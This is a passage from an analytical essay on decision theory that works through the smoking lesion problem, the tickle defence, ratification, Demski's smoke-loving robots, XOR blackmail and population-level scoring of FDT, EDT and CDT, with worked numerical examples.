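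This doesn't obviously count in FDT's favour. A further reply defends the causal robot by recasting the case as a choice about a magic sword, which guides good people to heroic deeds and gives evil people a lifelong itch. Someone who is good, but has reason to think she is probably evil, seems right to leave the sword alone. On this view, a robot that smokes is exploiting information about itself that it was not supposed to have. A defender of FDT could answer that the robot forms no belief about which kind it is, and only evaluates what its output would do in the cases where that output takes effect. I don't think the smoking lesion helps decide between these views, since smoking there is worth the same $1,000 to a person with the lesion whether or not she gets cancer.

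### Whose utilities count in the lesion-free case?

The term q × $1,000 in Fiona's sum is also strange. It covers the case where she doesn't have the lesion but smokes anyway, and it counts this smoking as a gain of $1,000, even though she would slightly dislike smoking without the lesion. Fiona, who has the lesion, is valuing that case with the utilities the lesion gives her.

Sjölander's diagram has the same feature in a simpler form. It has no arrow from the lesion to utility, on the assumption that the lesion affects utility only through smoking and cancer. If the lesion also changes how much a person enjoys a cigarette, the diagram should include that arrow.

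The reply with the altered payoffs attributes the trouble in the robot cases to this mismatch. A smoke-lover multiplies the probability that it is not a smoke-lover by the utility a smoke-lover would get, so it fails "to condition two factors of the same product on the same knowledge". The reply suggests valuing each case by the utilities the agent would have in that case.

This change replaces q × $1,000 with −q × $1 in Fiona's sum. The new term appears in both lines, as the old one did, so it cancels, and smoking still comes out ahead by p × $1,000.

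### One output for both kinds of agent

The choice of utilities does matter if a single output governs Fiona's act whether or not she has the lesion. Suppose Fiona doesn't know her own utilities, and her decision function receives only the information that she has the smoker's utilities with probability p and the non-smoker's with probability 1 − p. Agents with and without the lesion then supply the same input, so they must get the same output.

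Yudkowsky and Soares don't work out this version, but the sums are short. Valuing each case by the utilities she would have in it gives

EU(smoke) = p($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p)($990,000 − $1)

EU(refrain) = p($10,000) + (1 − p)($990,000)

The difference is p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × $1, which simplifies to $1,001 × p − $1. Smoking is better whenever p is greater than 1/1001, or just under a tenth of a percent. If p is 50%, it is better by $499.50. Below the threshold she refrains because she is too unlikely to enjoy the cigarette for it to be worth the $1 nuisance, not because of cancer.

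The size of the margin thus depends on two modelling choices: what the output controls and how the agent values the case where she has no lesion.

| When does her output control her act? | Utilities for the lesion-free case | Smoking wins by |
|---|---|---|
| Only if she has the lesion | The smoker's | $1,000 × p |
| Only if she has the lesion | The non-smoker's | $1,000 × p |
| Always | The smoker's | $1,000 |
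| Always | The non-smoker's | $1,001 × p − $1 |

The top row is Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model, and the third row corresponds to their informal argument. Only the bottom row's verdict depends on how common the lesion is, and even there FDT recommends refraining only if the lesion is very rare. No row contains a term for cancer, because the output doesn't affect the chance of cancer in any version.

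When the output always controls the act, the lesion affects desire but not output. But FDT agents who agree on p would then all smoke or all refrain, so any correlation between smoking and cancer would have to come from people who decide in some other way.

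## If the agent can notice her craving, does evidential theory smoke too?

Fiona, the agent in the formal model, cannot tell which desires she has, though most smokers can. In the usual statement of the problem, the smoker knows that smoking is worth $1,000 to her and that the lesion makes people love it. She therefore has evidence that she has the lesion before she smokes. Smoking may give her no further evidence, in which case an evidential agent would have no reason to refrain.

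Ellery Eells turned this thought into a defence of EDT in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. It is called the tickle defence, after an imaginary signal in Newcomb's problem. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes an agent who feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the million is in box B. If she feels it, she knows that the box is full, so her choice can't add to her evidence. Real agents have no such signal, but Eells argued that a reflective agent always has a substitute in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this knowledge a *metatickle*.

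### From the craving to the cigarette

Eells starts from an assumption about how the lesion gets anyone to smoke. It gives a rational person beliefs and desires that make smoking the best act for her, and it has no other influence on what she does. He also assumes that she believes this about herself and that she knows what her beliefs and desires are. Call a full description of them T. Two people who share T have the same reasons for and against smoking, so the one with the lesion is no more likely to smoke than the one without it:

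P(smoke | T and lesion) = P(smoke | T and no lesion)

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes out what follows. Independence runs both ways, so if the lesion makes no difference to the chance of smoking, smoking makes no difference to the chance of the lesion:

P(lesion | T and smoke) = P(lesion | T and refrain)

Smoking is a sign of cancer only because it is a sign of the lesion, and so

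P(cancer | T and smoke) = P(cancer | T and refrain)

The agent knows T, so these are the probabilities she should put into EDT's formula. They are the same for both acts, so the expected value of smoking is $1,000 higher, as it is for a causal agent.

An example with numbers makes this easier to see. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that it raises the chance of a craving from 10% to 90%. Suppose also that 90% of people with the craving smoke and 10% of people without it do, whether or not they have the lesion. A thousand people then divide like this:

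| | Lesion | No lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 405 | 45 | 90% |
| Craving, refrains | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| No craving, smokes | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| No craving, refrains | 45 | 405 | 10% |

An evidential agent who knows these figures but hasn't checked whether she has the craving compares all the smokers with all the refrainers. The lesion is present in 410 of the 500 smokers and 90 of the 500 refrainers. With the cancer rates of the original problem, smoking has an expected value of $187,400 and refraining $813,600, so she refrains.

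Then she notices the craving. Only the top two rows now describe people like her, and in both of them 90% have the lesion. Her chance of cancer is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 1% = 89.2% whatever she does, which gives

V(smoke) = 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000

V(refrain) = 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $108,000

So she smokes. Refraining is worth about $700,000 less to her than it was a moment ago, but the loss came when she noticed the craving, and leaving the cigarette alone won't undo it. (EDT can score refraining here because 50 people in the table refrain in spite of the craving.)

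In his book, Eells relied on the assumption that the effects of a common cause are independent of each other once one knows whether the cause is present. The smoking story stipulates this independence. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later defended EDT without the assumption and held that the defence depends on the nature of rational deliberation, not the nature of causality.

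### How well does she have to know herself?

The defence fails if the lesion causes smoking other than through a craving. A lesion that changed how people decide, instead of what they want, would leave no craving to notice. A faulty gene might also make smoking a bad sign without working through the agent's reasons. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), answers that her real choice in such a case is between not smoking and *trying* to smoke. Trying is no sign of the gene, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz accepts this answer in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*.

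He is more worried about the assumption that she knows her desires. Suppose that, in the example, she is only 99% sure that she feels the craving, and that she expects her own act to follow the craving as other people's acts do. Refraining would then be some evidence that she was mistaken about the craving. The evidence is weak, but because a life is at stake, the expected value of refraining is still about $63,000 higher than that of smoking. On these figures, she has to be about 99.986% sure of the craving before EDT favors smoking.

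In 1981, the causal theorist David Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that a decision theory should also advise people who fall short of this, such as someone who can't "quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires" until he acts. Huttegger replies that the same objection could be made to any theory. A causal agent has to weigh every relevant causal relationship, which may also be too hard for her. He argues that we should judge which theory is the better guide by comparing how they do with agents who are able to follow them.

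Huttegger also argues that the agents for whom the defence fails lack *integrity*. An agent has integrity if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts as correct. If she would still learn something about the lesion from her act after examining herself fully, she must think that something else is also influencing what she does. She is then partly a spectator of her own behaviour, which is an odd position, though Huttegger doesn't call it irrational.

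Schwarz thinks the demand for self-knowledge rests on a confusion. Some defenders of EDT suggest that an agent who didn't know her utilities couldn't apply a decision rule at all. On his view, a decision theory only has to pick out an act given the utilities she in fact has, and she can perform that act without being in a position to know its expected utility. If he is right, an agent can be ignorant of her desires and still be perfectly rational, and Eells can't dismiss her as a defective case.

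An evidential agent who knows her cravings perfectly may still refuse to smoke. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds an honest, all-knowing predictor who tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't. Smoking would then prove that she has the lesion, whatever she already knows about her cravings, so the evidential agent refrains. An FDT agent would smoke, because her decision affects whether the predictor can truthfully make the announcement but not whether she has the lesion.

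### Ratification

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* is the standard source for EDT, reached the same verdict on smoking without mentioning common causes. His agent judges her options as she expects to see them after she has decided but before she acts. A decision is *ratifiable* if, supposing she has made it, she still prefers to carry it out.

If the agent from the table decides to refrain before she has noticed any craving, that decision puts her chance of having the lesion at 18% and makes refraining worth $813,600. But if she then changed her mind, the chance would still be 18%, and smoking would be worth $814,600. She would rather smoke, so the decision to refrain is not ratifiable. If she decides to smoke, the chance is 82%, and smoking is worth $187,400 against $186,400 for refraining, so only the decision to smoke is ratifiable. This method works if her decision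 already carries all the evidence that her act would carry, so that a last-minute change of mind gives her no new evidence about the lesion.

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in much detail how an agent reaches this informed state, and Brian Skyrms showed in the 1980s that she might never reach it. In his model, she keeps a running estimate of how likely she is to perform each act and shifts it towards whichever act currently looks better. The evidential link between the act and the state of the world weakens as she becomes surer of what she will do. Skyrms worked this out for Newcomb's problem, but the smoker's payoffs are the same. An undecided smoker sees a strong link and leans towards refraining. As she becomes surer that she will refrain, the link weakens until the lesion is only 1/980 more probable given smoking than given refraining. The two acts are then equally good, so her deliberation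 stops with her almost certain to refrain. She ends up smoking only if she was nearly certain to smoke when she began.

Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which agents also feel some urgency to act, which breaks the deadlock. Huttegger objects that EDT doesn't evaluate whether an agent is hasty or slow, so Eells had produced a new theory. In Huttegger's own model, the link keeps weakening as long as the agent thinks about herself, even while the two acts are tied, and the tie then breaks in favour of smoking. Huttegger's account seems better, because a tie between two acts is a poor reason to stop examining one's motives when there is more to find out.

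The defence also had the wider aim of showing that EDT always gives correct answers, which would make CDT "superfluous", as *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) puts it. This is much harder to establish. According to *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), the kind of deliberation Eells described would not always settle on the right action, even if it always removed the misleading evidence. Khan finds a similar difficulty when she applies Huttegger's model to a puzzle in which Death predicts whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits in the city he predicts. The outcome of the agent's deliberation depends on the exact path it takes. The smoker avoids this problem because smoking is better for her whether or not she has the lesion, so once the misleading link is gone, she has no reason left not to smoke.

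### Is it still the same problem?

If the defence succeeds, the smoking lesion is no longer a counterexample to EDT or a useful test. Neal reports Ahmed's remark that an agent who can sense whether she has the craving isn't in a real smoking lesion case, meaning one that could help us choose between EDT and CDT. Neal agrees and thinks we should look for a version in which the two theories lead to different choices.

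He also finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever". Nearly everyone thinks the agent should smoke, but he doubts they think so because she has already learned the bad news from her craving. He suspects they are reasoning about causes, and that defenders of EDT add the craving afterwards to keep causes out of the explanation. He may well be right about most people, but this isn't an objection to the defence, which is about what EDT implies, not how anyone came to believe that she should smoke.

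The theories give different verdicts only if the agent acts on her love of smoking without knowing she has it.

### Robots that cannot read their own desires

Abram Demski's two-module robots, from *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), act on desires they can't observe, so the tickle defence doesn't apply to them.

Demski also objected that the usual story assumes people with the lesion smoke more than others. But if everyone followed simple EDT, hardly anyone would smoke, and smoking would no longer be evidence of the lesion. Stating the problem properly requires explaining where the correlation comes from when all the agents follow the same theory.

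Half of the robots are smoke-lovers. The hunter has a list of their serial numbers and destroys all of them and no other robots. Each robot knows this but doesn't know its own type. Demski's original version has these payoffs:

| | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

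A smoke-lover that follows CDT assigns a 50% probability to being destroyed whether or not it smokes. It values smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. The other robots value smoking at −51, so they abstain. FDT gives the same advice, by the same reasoning as with the altered payoffs.

The evidential robots' behavior is harder to work out, because how strongly smoking indicates a robot's type depends on how often each type smokes. Demski has every robot act at random with a tiny probability ε, so that neither act has probability zero. If both types smoke only by accident, smoking is no evidence of type, so the smoke-lovers might as well enjoy it. But if all the smoke-lovers smoke, smoking becomes nearly conclusive evidence of being one, and they want to stop. The population therefore settles somewhere between these two extremes.

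A commenter on the essay found out where. Let n be the share of robots that are smoke-lovers, and suppose that smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the others, who smoke with probability ε. When ε is very small,

P(destroyed | smokes) = kn / (kn + 1 − n)

P(destroyed | abstains) = n

Smoking brings a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure and destruction costs it 100, so the two acts are equally good when the first probability is 0.1 higher than the second. Solving for k gives

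k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

With equal numbers of each type, n is 0.5 and k is 1.5. If robots smoke by accident 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5% of the time. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, and a smoke-lover values both acts at −50. The formula holds as long as fewer than 90% of robots are smoke-lovers. Above that level, even a robot that abstains expects the hunter to come for it, so smoking raises its expected risk by less, and smoke-lovers smoke with probability 10 − 9/n. If 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, this is about 53%. The commenter checked both results with a computer simulation.

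In the equal population, evidential smoke-lovers hardly ever smoke, but the hunter still destroys all of them. They give up 10 units of pleasure and gain nothing, which is the same mistake that EDT's critics saw in the original problem.

According to Demski, choosing a policy in advance wouldn't help the robots, because they already know so little about their type that knowing less would be no use. One commenter proposed that they rewrite themselves as causal agents that consult their true utilities. A reply pointed out that robots of the other type would refuse, since their true utilities might favour smoking, which they consider a waste. They would prefer to write a dislike of smoking into the new program, but they would learn their type by doing so.

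### Two utility functions in one sum

Another commenter argued that the robots are not a fair test of EDT because, as in Fiona's calculation, a smoke-lover values smoking at +10 even in the case where it is not a smoke-lover. Correcting this mismatch makes a large difference to the evidential robots, though it made none to Fiona.

With the correction, a robot's sum becomes

V(act) = P(smoke-lover | act) × (value to a smoke-lover) + P(other | act) × (value to another robot)

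Every robot now does the same calculation and makes the same choice, so smoking is not evidence of a robot's type. With equal numbers of each type, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining is worth −50, so all the robots smoke. A causal robot that corrected its calculation in the same way would also smoke, and no Newcomb-like problem remains.

The arithmetic is right, but the correction changes the robots. In Demski's story, the smoke-lovers' desires influence what they do. After the correction they don't, and robots that dislike smoking smoke too. If fewer than one robot in eleven were a smoke-lover, the smoke-lovers would all abstain. EDT no longer faces the problem because the correction has removed the correlation between type and behaviour that created it.

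The mismatch can't be the whole explanation of EDT's failure either, because Demski's causal robots make the same mismatched valuation and still smoke. The evidential robots go wrong because they combine it with treating their own acts as evidence about their type. The commenter does have a good case against CDT, in which the payoffs are altered and a causal smoke-lover does worse by abstaining. That case shows that CDT can also fail when desires are hidden, but it doesn't show that EDT succeeds with the original payoffs.

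Demski tried to find a rule that would handle both cases. A robot would update on the act it was considering, then calculate how much better that act was than the alternative, holding the updated probabilities fixed. Demski noted that this resembles Jeffrey's proposal. With the original payoffs, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking and loses 10 by abstaining, so it smokes. With the altered payoffs, smoking again gains 10, but abstaining gains 90 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | abstains), which is more than 10 whenever that probability is below 80%. The robot therefore abstains and makes the same mistake as the causal robot, as Demski conceded.

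This kind of trouble seems to require ignorance of one's own desires, not just of any fact that bears on the decision. Another commenter imagined an agent considering a mission with an even chance of success, worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent can give up 10 to do a calculation that will change the chance to either 1% or 99%. The commenter argued that evidential agents could not settle on always calculating first. If they did, going on the mission would be a sign of having got the good answer, so an agent could skip the calculation and just go. They would probably calculate most of the time and sometimes go without it. Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including the fact that it hasn't done the calculation. The commenter then gave up the example, except as an illustration of how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT recommend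 different actions.

### What still divides EDT from FDT

The robots do separate the two theories, since an FDT smoke-lover smokes and an EDT smoke-lover almost never does. But this requires a desire that controls the agent's act but is missing from her beliefs. If she knows about the desire, her act gives her no new evidence about the lesion. If her ignorance extends to how she values outcomes, her act no longer depends on her type. In both cases EDT smokes too, at least when the lesion is not very rare.

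Real people are probably somewhere between Eells's agent and Demski's robots. They know roughly what they want, but EDT requires more certainty than that to recommend smoking when $1,000,000 is at stake against $1,000. For someone who is 99% sure of her craving, the theories still disagree, and FDT gives the advice that nearly everyone accepts. An FDT agent can reach that verdict without knowing her craving at all. This advantage is modest because it disappears in the textbook case, where the agent knows exactly how much she would enjoy the cigarette.

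Yudkowsky and Soares accept that either the tickle defence or ratification gives a version of EDT that smokes, but they think the problem still reveals a fundamental weakness in EDT that neither remedy fixes in some other cases. They add that this version of EDT also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells intended that result, because he thought the predictor must be relying on something in the agent's beliefs and desires, which she can discover for herself. This version of EDT therefore agrees with FDT about smoking but not about Newcomb's problem, where FDT takes only one box. Simple EDT also takes one box, but it refuses to smoke.

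She needn't disagree about the boxes, however. Huttegger allows that a predictor may know more about how she makes decisions than she can learn by reflection. Her choice would then still be evidence about what is in box B even after she had learned all she could by reflection, so she might take only that box. An evidential agent who knew her own cravings well, but not everything the predictor knew about her, could therefore smoke and take one box without appealing to subjunctive dependence.

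## Does smoking leave functional decision theorists better off than evidential ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that smoking is the right choice in the smoking lesion problem, and also that functional decision theorists get more utility in it than evidential ones. They prefer to compare theories by utility rather than by dominance, since each theory has its own notion of dominance. (By EDT's notion, refraining dominates smoking.) They define "utility achieved" as the average they would expect an agent to get if she faced the dilemma repeatedly. No one could literally face it repeatedly, because the lesion is lifelong and the cancer is fatal, but many people can each face it once.

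### A population in which half have the lesion

In the formal model with two sets of desires, if 1,000 people all follow FDT and 500 of them have the lesion, those 500 smoke and the others don't.

| | People | Deaths from cancer | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smokes | 500 | 495 | $11,000 |
| No lesion, refrains | 500 | 5 | $990,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | $500,500 |

If all 1,000 refrain instead, the same 500 people die and the average is $500,000. FDT comes out ahead by $500 per person, because half of the people enjoy smoking and the pleasure is worth $1,000 to each of them. The gap shrinks as the lesion gets rarer, falling to $10 if 1% of people have it.

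In the first population, smokers die at 99 times the rate of refrainers, though smoking harms nobody. Someone who saw only the death records would probably campaign against smoking. If the campaign persuaded all 500 smokers to quit, 495 of them would still die, and each of the 500 would lose $1,000 worth of pleasure.

One-boxers often challenge two-boxers by asking, "Why ain'cha rich?" An evidential theorist can ask smokers much the same question, since on these figures they are on average $979,000 worse off than refrainers. A defender of FDT who uses this argument in Newcomb's problem needs a reason to reject it here.

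This is because the table compares people who differ both in what they do and in whether they have the lesion. Changing everyone's theory changes only what they do. In Newcomb's problem, changing everyone's theory before the predictor examines them also changes what is in the boxes, so a population of FDT agents averages $990,000 and a population of two-boxers $11,000. Comparing whole populations favours smoking and taking one box, as FDT recommends.

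It doesn't favour FDT over CDT on smoking. Causal agents who love smoking smoke, the others don't, and they also average $500,500.

### The evidential agent's false beliefs

Yudkowsky and Soares use the name Eve for an agent who follows simple EDT. Eve doesn't smoke because she believes that smokers have the lesion and non-smokers don't. After working through the problem, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have treated her unfairly. Like Abram Demski, they point out that if Eve lives among evidential agents, none of them smoke, so there is no correlation for her to respond to and her beliefs are false.

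For them to be true, Eve would have to live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing that they do, and without knowing her own desires. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people follow FDT and 500 follow EDT, with the lesion in half of each group. The only smokers are the 250 FDT agents with the lesion. The 750 refrainers include the 250 EDT agents who have it. Eve calculates from the overall figures that smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining about $663,000. But those figures combine FDT and EDT agents. Among the EDT agents, who choose as she does, everyone refrains and half have the lesion, so her refraining isn't evidence that she lacks it.

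The concession is damaging because Yudkowsky and Soares say they will test agents only where the agents' models are accurate. They remark that someone could give Eve a model of checkers when she is really playing chess, but that her losses would be little evidence of how well she makes decisions. By that standard, her losses in the smoking lesion problem are also little evidence of her skill.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused", say they include it only for its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. It is odd, then, that their paper's abstract lists the smoking lesion among FDT's successes.

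Part of the original claim is still defensible, though. Suppose that evidential agents can't observe their desires, like Demski's robots, and that their beliefs about one another are accurate. They settle at the point where smoking raises the probability of the lesion by only 1/980 compared with refraining. If people without the lesion smoke by accident once in 1,000 occasions, people with it smoke about 1.004 times in 1,000. Hardly anyone smokes, and the average payoff stays within a dollar or so of $500,000. So EDT can cost its followers nearly $500 each even when their beliefs are accurate.

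This result still depends on people not being able to tell whether they love smoking, so the case is weak evidence for FDT and gives no reason to prefer it to CDT or to a self-aware version of EDT. In his referee report, Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares fault EDT over medical cases that its defenders have argued would have to be highly unusual. The two sides largely agree about the smoking lesion, at least.

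### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares think that EDT has a real defect and that other cases show it more clearly. In their first case, Eve chooses between $1 and $100. If she is certain that she will take the $1, she can't condition on taking the $100, and they conclude that she takes the $1. Schwarz objects that if conditioning on an impossible act gives no value at all, it doesn't follow that the other act is better.

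The *cosmic ray problem* avoids this objection by making both acts possible. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent's brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do. If she learns this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose Eve believes she almost always takes the $1. Then if she takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly hit her, and she loses $900 overall. So she takes the $1. Her belief is true, since she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her.

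An agent who follows causal decision theory or FDT takes the $100. Neither choice causes a cosmic ray, so she ignores the correlation, which disappears because she takes the money.

How often would Eve fall into this trap? Let the chance of a ray be one in a million, and suppose she thinks there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that she will decide on the $100 by herself. If she takes it, the odds are now ten to one that no ray was involved:

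V(take $100) = $100 − (1/11) × $1,000 = about $9

That is more than $1, so she takes the $100. The trap works only on an agent who is already almost certain that she will choose badly. It does support a narrower complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares also make, that Eve's choice depends on what she already expects to do.

### XOR blackmail

Their main case against EDT doesn't depend on such odd expectations. Soares and Fallenstein devised it for *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), where the victim is an automated stock trader that gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. In the later version, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies and never errs finds out whether the rumour is true, and forecasts what she would do on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends it only if exactly one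 of these is true:

- there are no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- there are termites, and she will not pay.

She receives the letter, which explains all this. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name *XOR blackmail* because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor has no power to put termites in the house and doesn't threaten to.

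| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter | No letter |
| Termites | No letter | Letter |

Eve has the letter, so she is in one of the two cells marked "Letter". She pays because if she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000.

Suppose 1,000 homeowners have all heard the rumour, and it is true of ten of them. If they are all payers, the predictor writes to the 990 with sound houses and collects $990,000. If they all refuse, the predictor writes to the ten with termites and collects nothing. Ten houses have termites either way, so the average loss is $10,990 for payers and $10,000 for refusers.

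As with smoking, the people who do what EDT recommends look better off, because among those who get the letter, every payer has a sound house and every refuser has termites. Levinstein and Soares admit that some readers will feel tempted to pay, but answer that being willing to pay doesn't change how often people have termites. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* they use this case, rather than the smoking lesion, as their decisive counterexample to EDT.

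Knowing herself better doesn't help Eve here. The tickle defence works for the smoker because the lesion affects her act through her desires, but termites have no influence on what Eve wants. Her act is evidence about termites only because the predictor decided whether to write by looking at both. Let T again be a full description of her beliefs and desires. Then

P(termites | T, letter and pay) = 0

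P(termites | T, letter and refuse) = 1

No amount of detail in T brings these two numbers together, as long as she still gives each act some chance.

Jeffrey's ratification test doesn't help either, because this predictor foresees the act itself. If she decided to pay and then kept her money, that would still prove that she had termites. Yudkowsky and Soares think the only way to stop her paying is to make her certain that she won't, so that she can't condition on paying. Someone would have to work out the right choice for her and then convince her that she would make it.

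CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay, but for different reasons. A causal agent holds the letter and the termites fixed, so she concludes that paying would only lose her $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that if her decision function returned "pay", she would receive the letter in different circumstances, but her house would be no less likely to have termites. So this case, like the smoking lesion, separates FDT from EDT but not from CDT. Its advantage over the smoking lesion is that an evidential agent can have accurate beliefs and know her own inclinations and still pay.

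It does need a perfect predictor, or at least a very good one. Isaacs and Levinstein try to do without one in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024). In their example, a prisoner named John will go free if a hidden coin landed heads and face torture if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is green 90% of the time after heads and red 90% of the time after tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. His captors then wipe his memory, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

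John sees red. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the chance of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, he might be in the second round. Either he saw red in the first round, in which case the second light is uninformative and the chance is still 90%, or he saw green, in which case the two lights cancel out and the chance is 50%. His overall chance is somewhere in between, so EDT recommends spending a dollar to weaken his own evidence. CDT and FDT recommend keeping it. This case has no predictor, but the calculation relies on a disputed view about what people should believe when they don't know what time it is. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one rival view, paying brings John no good news. XOR blackmail avoids this problem and seems the better replacement for the smoking lesion.

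### Scoring a theory as a policy

The population comparisons above assume that we should judge a theory by what would happen if everyone had it. Sjölander formalizes this by imagining a policy-maker who is deciding which decision theory to promote, perhaps through schools or regulation. The score of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility there would be if everyone's theory were set to d. Sjölander wants such a measure because the formulas in EDT and CDT score acts rather than theories, and because a fair comparison needs one standard for all theories.

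Sjölander then proves two results. They assume that people have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to calculate, and that a theory affects their utility only through their acts. CDT then scores at least as well as EDT, and *personal decision theory*, which Sjölander introduces, scores at least as well as any theory. A follower of personal decision theory maximises her own utility, whereas CDT, as Sjölander defines it, has everyone choose the act that is best on average for the population. Applied to the 1,000 people above, with smoking worth −$1 to those without the lesion, the measure gives these scores:

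| Theory given to everyone | Who smokes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple EDT | Nobody | $500,000 |
| CDT, as Sjölander defines it | Everybody | $500,499.50 |
| Personal decision theory | People with the lesion | $500,500 |
| FDT | People with the lesion | $500,500 |

Sjölander doesn't score FDT, but the last row follows from the formal model. FDT matches the best possible score here, and its followers need less knowledge to do it. A follower of personal decision theory with correct beliefs knows exactly what would happen to her after each act, including whether she will get cancer.

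Eve's false beliefs are a problem here too. Sjölander points out that the lesion can influence who smokes only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT, and finds a "touch of circularity" in the assumption that evidential agents have correct beliefs. Their beliefs about smokers determine who smokes, which in turn determines whether those beliefs are correct. Sjölander replies that the belief comes first and the facts may turn out to match it. This reply is not very reassuring in the smoker's case, because if the belief leads everyone to refrain, there are no smokers left for it to be correct about.

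In Newcomb's problem, which theory scores higher depends on how the predictor works. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-box prediction rises when everyone switches from EDT to CDT. With $1,000 in one box and a possible $1,000,000 in the other, CDT scores higher only if Δ is below 1/1000. If the predictor relies on age, sex and education, switching theories doesn't change the prediction, so Δ is zero and two-boxers do better. Δ may be large if the predictor relies on something the theory affects, such as eye movements or brain activity, in which case one-boxers do better. The same calculation applies to the smoking lesion, with cancer in place of the prediction. Switching theories doesn't change anyone's chance of cancer, so Δ is zero and a theory that recommends smoking scores higher.

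### Does everyone have to accept that measure?

Schwarz wrote in 2018 that whether FDT agents do better than others depends first on how one measures success. One could take a choice as given and ask who gets more out of it. Someone who can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other gets more by taking both, as CDT recommends. One could also count the better choices that FDT agents tend to face because predictors treat them differently. An engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime would use this second measure. Even then, Schwarz says, the answer depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might set out to punish agents who use FDT.

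In a 2019 reply to a reader, he granted that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is an adequate test of a decision theory. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about".

The choice between these tests hardly matters for the smoking lesion, though it matters a great deal for Newcomb's problem. Schwarz's preferred test takes the person's lesion and her fate as given, and a person who loves smoking then gains $1,000 by smoking. Sjölander's policy-maker ranks the options the same way. Refraining does better only if one compares a population's smokers with its refrainers, and a defender of EDT will say that this is the right comparison. So the claim that FDT achieves more utility is true on most measures, but it can't persuade an evidential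 theorist who doesn't already accept one of them. MacAskill makes this objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and calls such comparisons question-begging.

MacAskill's argument about daughters is less convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone, whatever theory they hold, would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answers that this depends on the world she lives in, and that if she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. That would be a mistake in the population above, where half of the people following each theory have the lesion. A daughter who follows FDT can expect $500,500, and one who follows EDT can expect $500,000. Hearing that she didn't smoke would be good news, but hearing that she followed a theory on which nobody smokes would not. MacAskill's hope makes sense only if following EDT were itself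 a sign of not having the gene.

Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT is supposed to do best by the probabilities an agent has before she learns anything in the problem. MacAskill objects that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should order hummus. Demski can easily reply that the best plan at the start was "try both and then order the one I like". The smoker learns nothing relevant before she chooses, so smoking again scores higher on this measure, by the same small margin.

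Yudkowsky and Soares limit their general claim to "fair" dilemmas, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, if someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the FDT agent always loses and other agents may win. That seems unfair to her, but they don't know how to specify the equivalent game for a causal agent in general.

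Read strictly, their definition also excludes the smoking lesion, because whether the smoker lives depends on her lesion and not on anything she does. Schwarz makes the same point about the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. A looser reading would require only that an agent's theory affect her fortunes solely through her acts, which is one of Sjölander's two assumptions. The smoking lesion meets this requirement, but Newcomb's problem does not in Sjölander's model, where a change of theory can alter the prediction other than through her act. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, insist that the predictor cares only about what the agent will do.

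## What if the lesion changes the decision rule instead of the desire?

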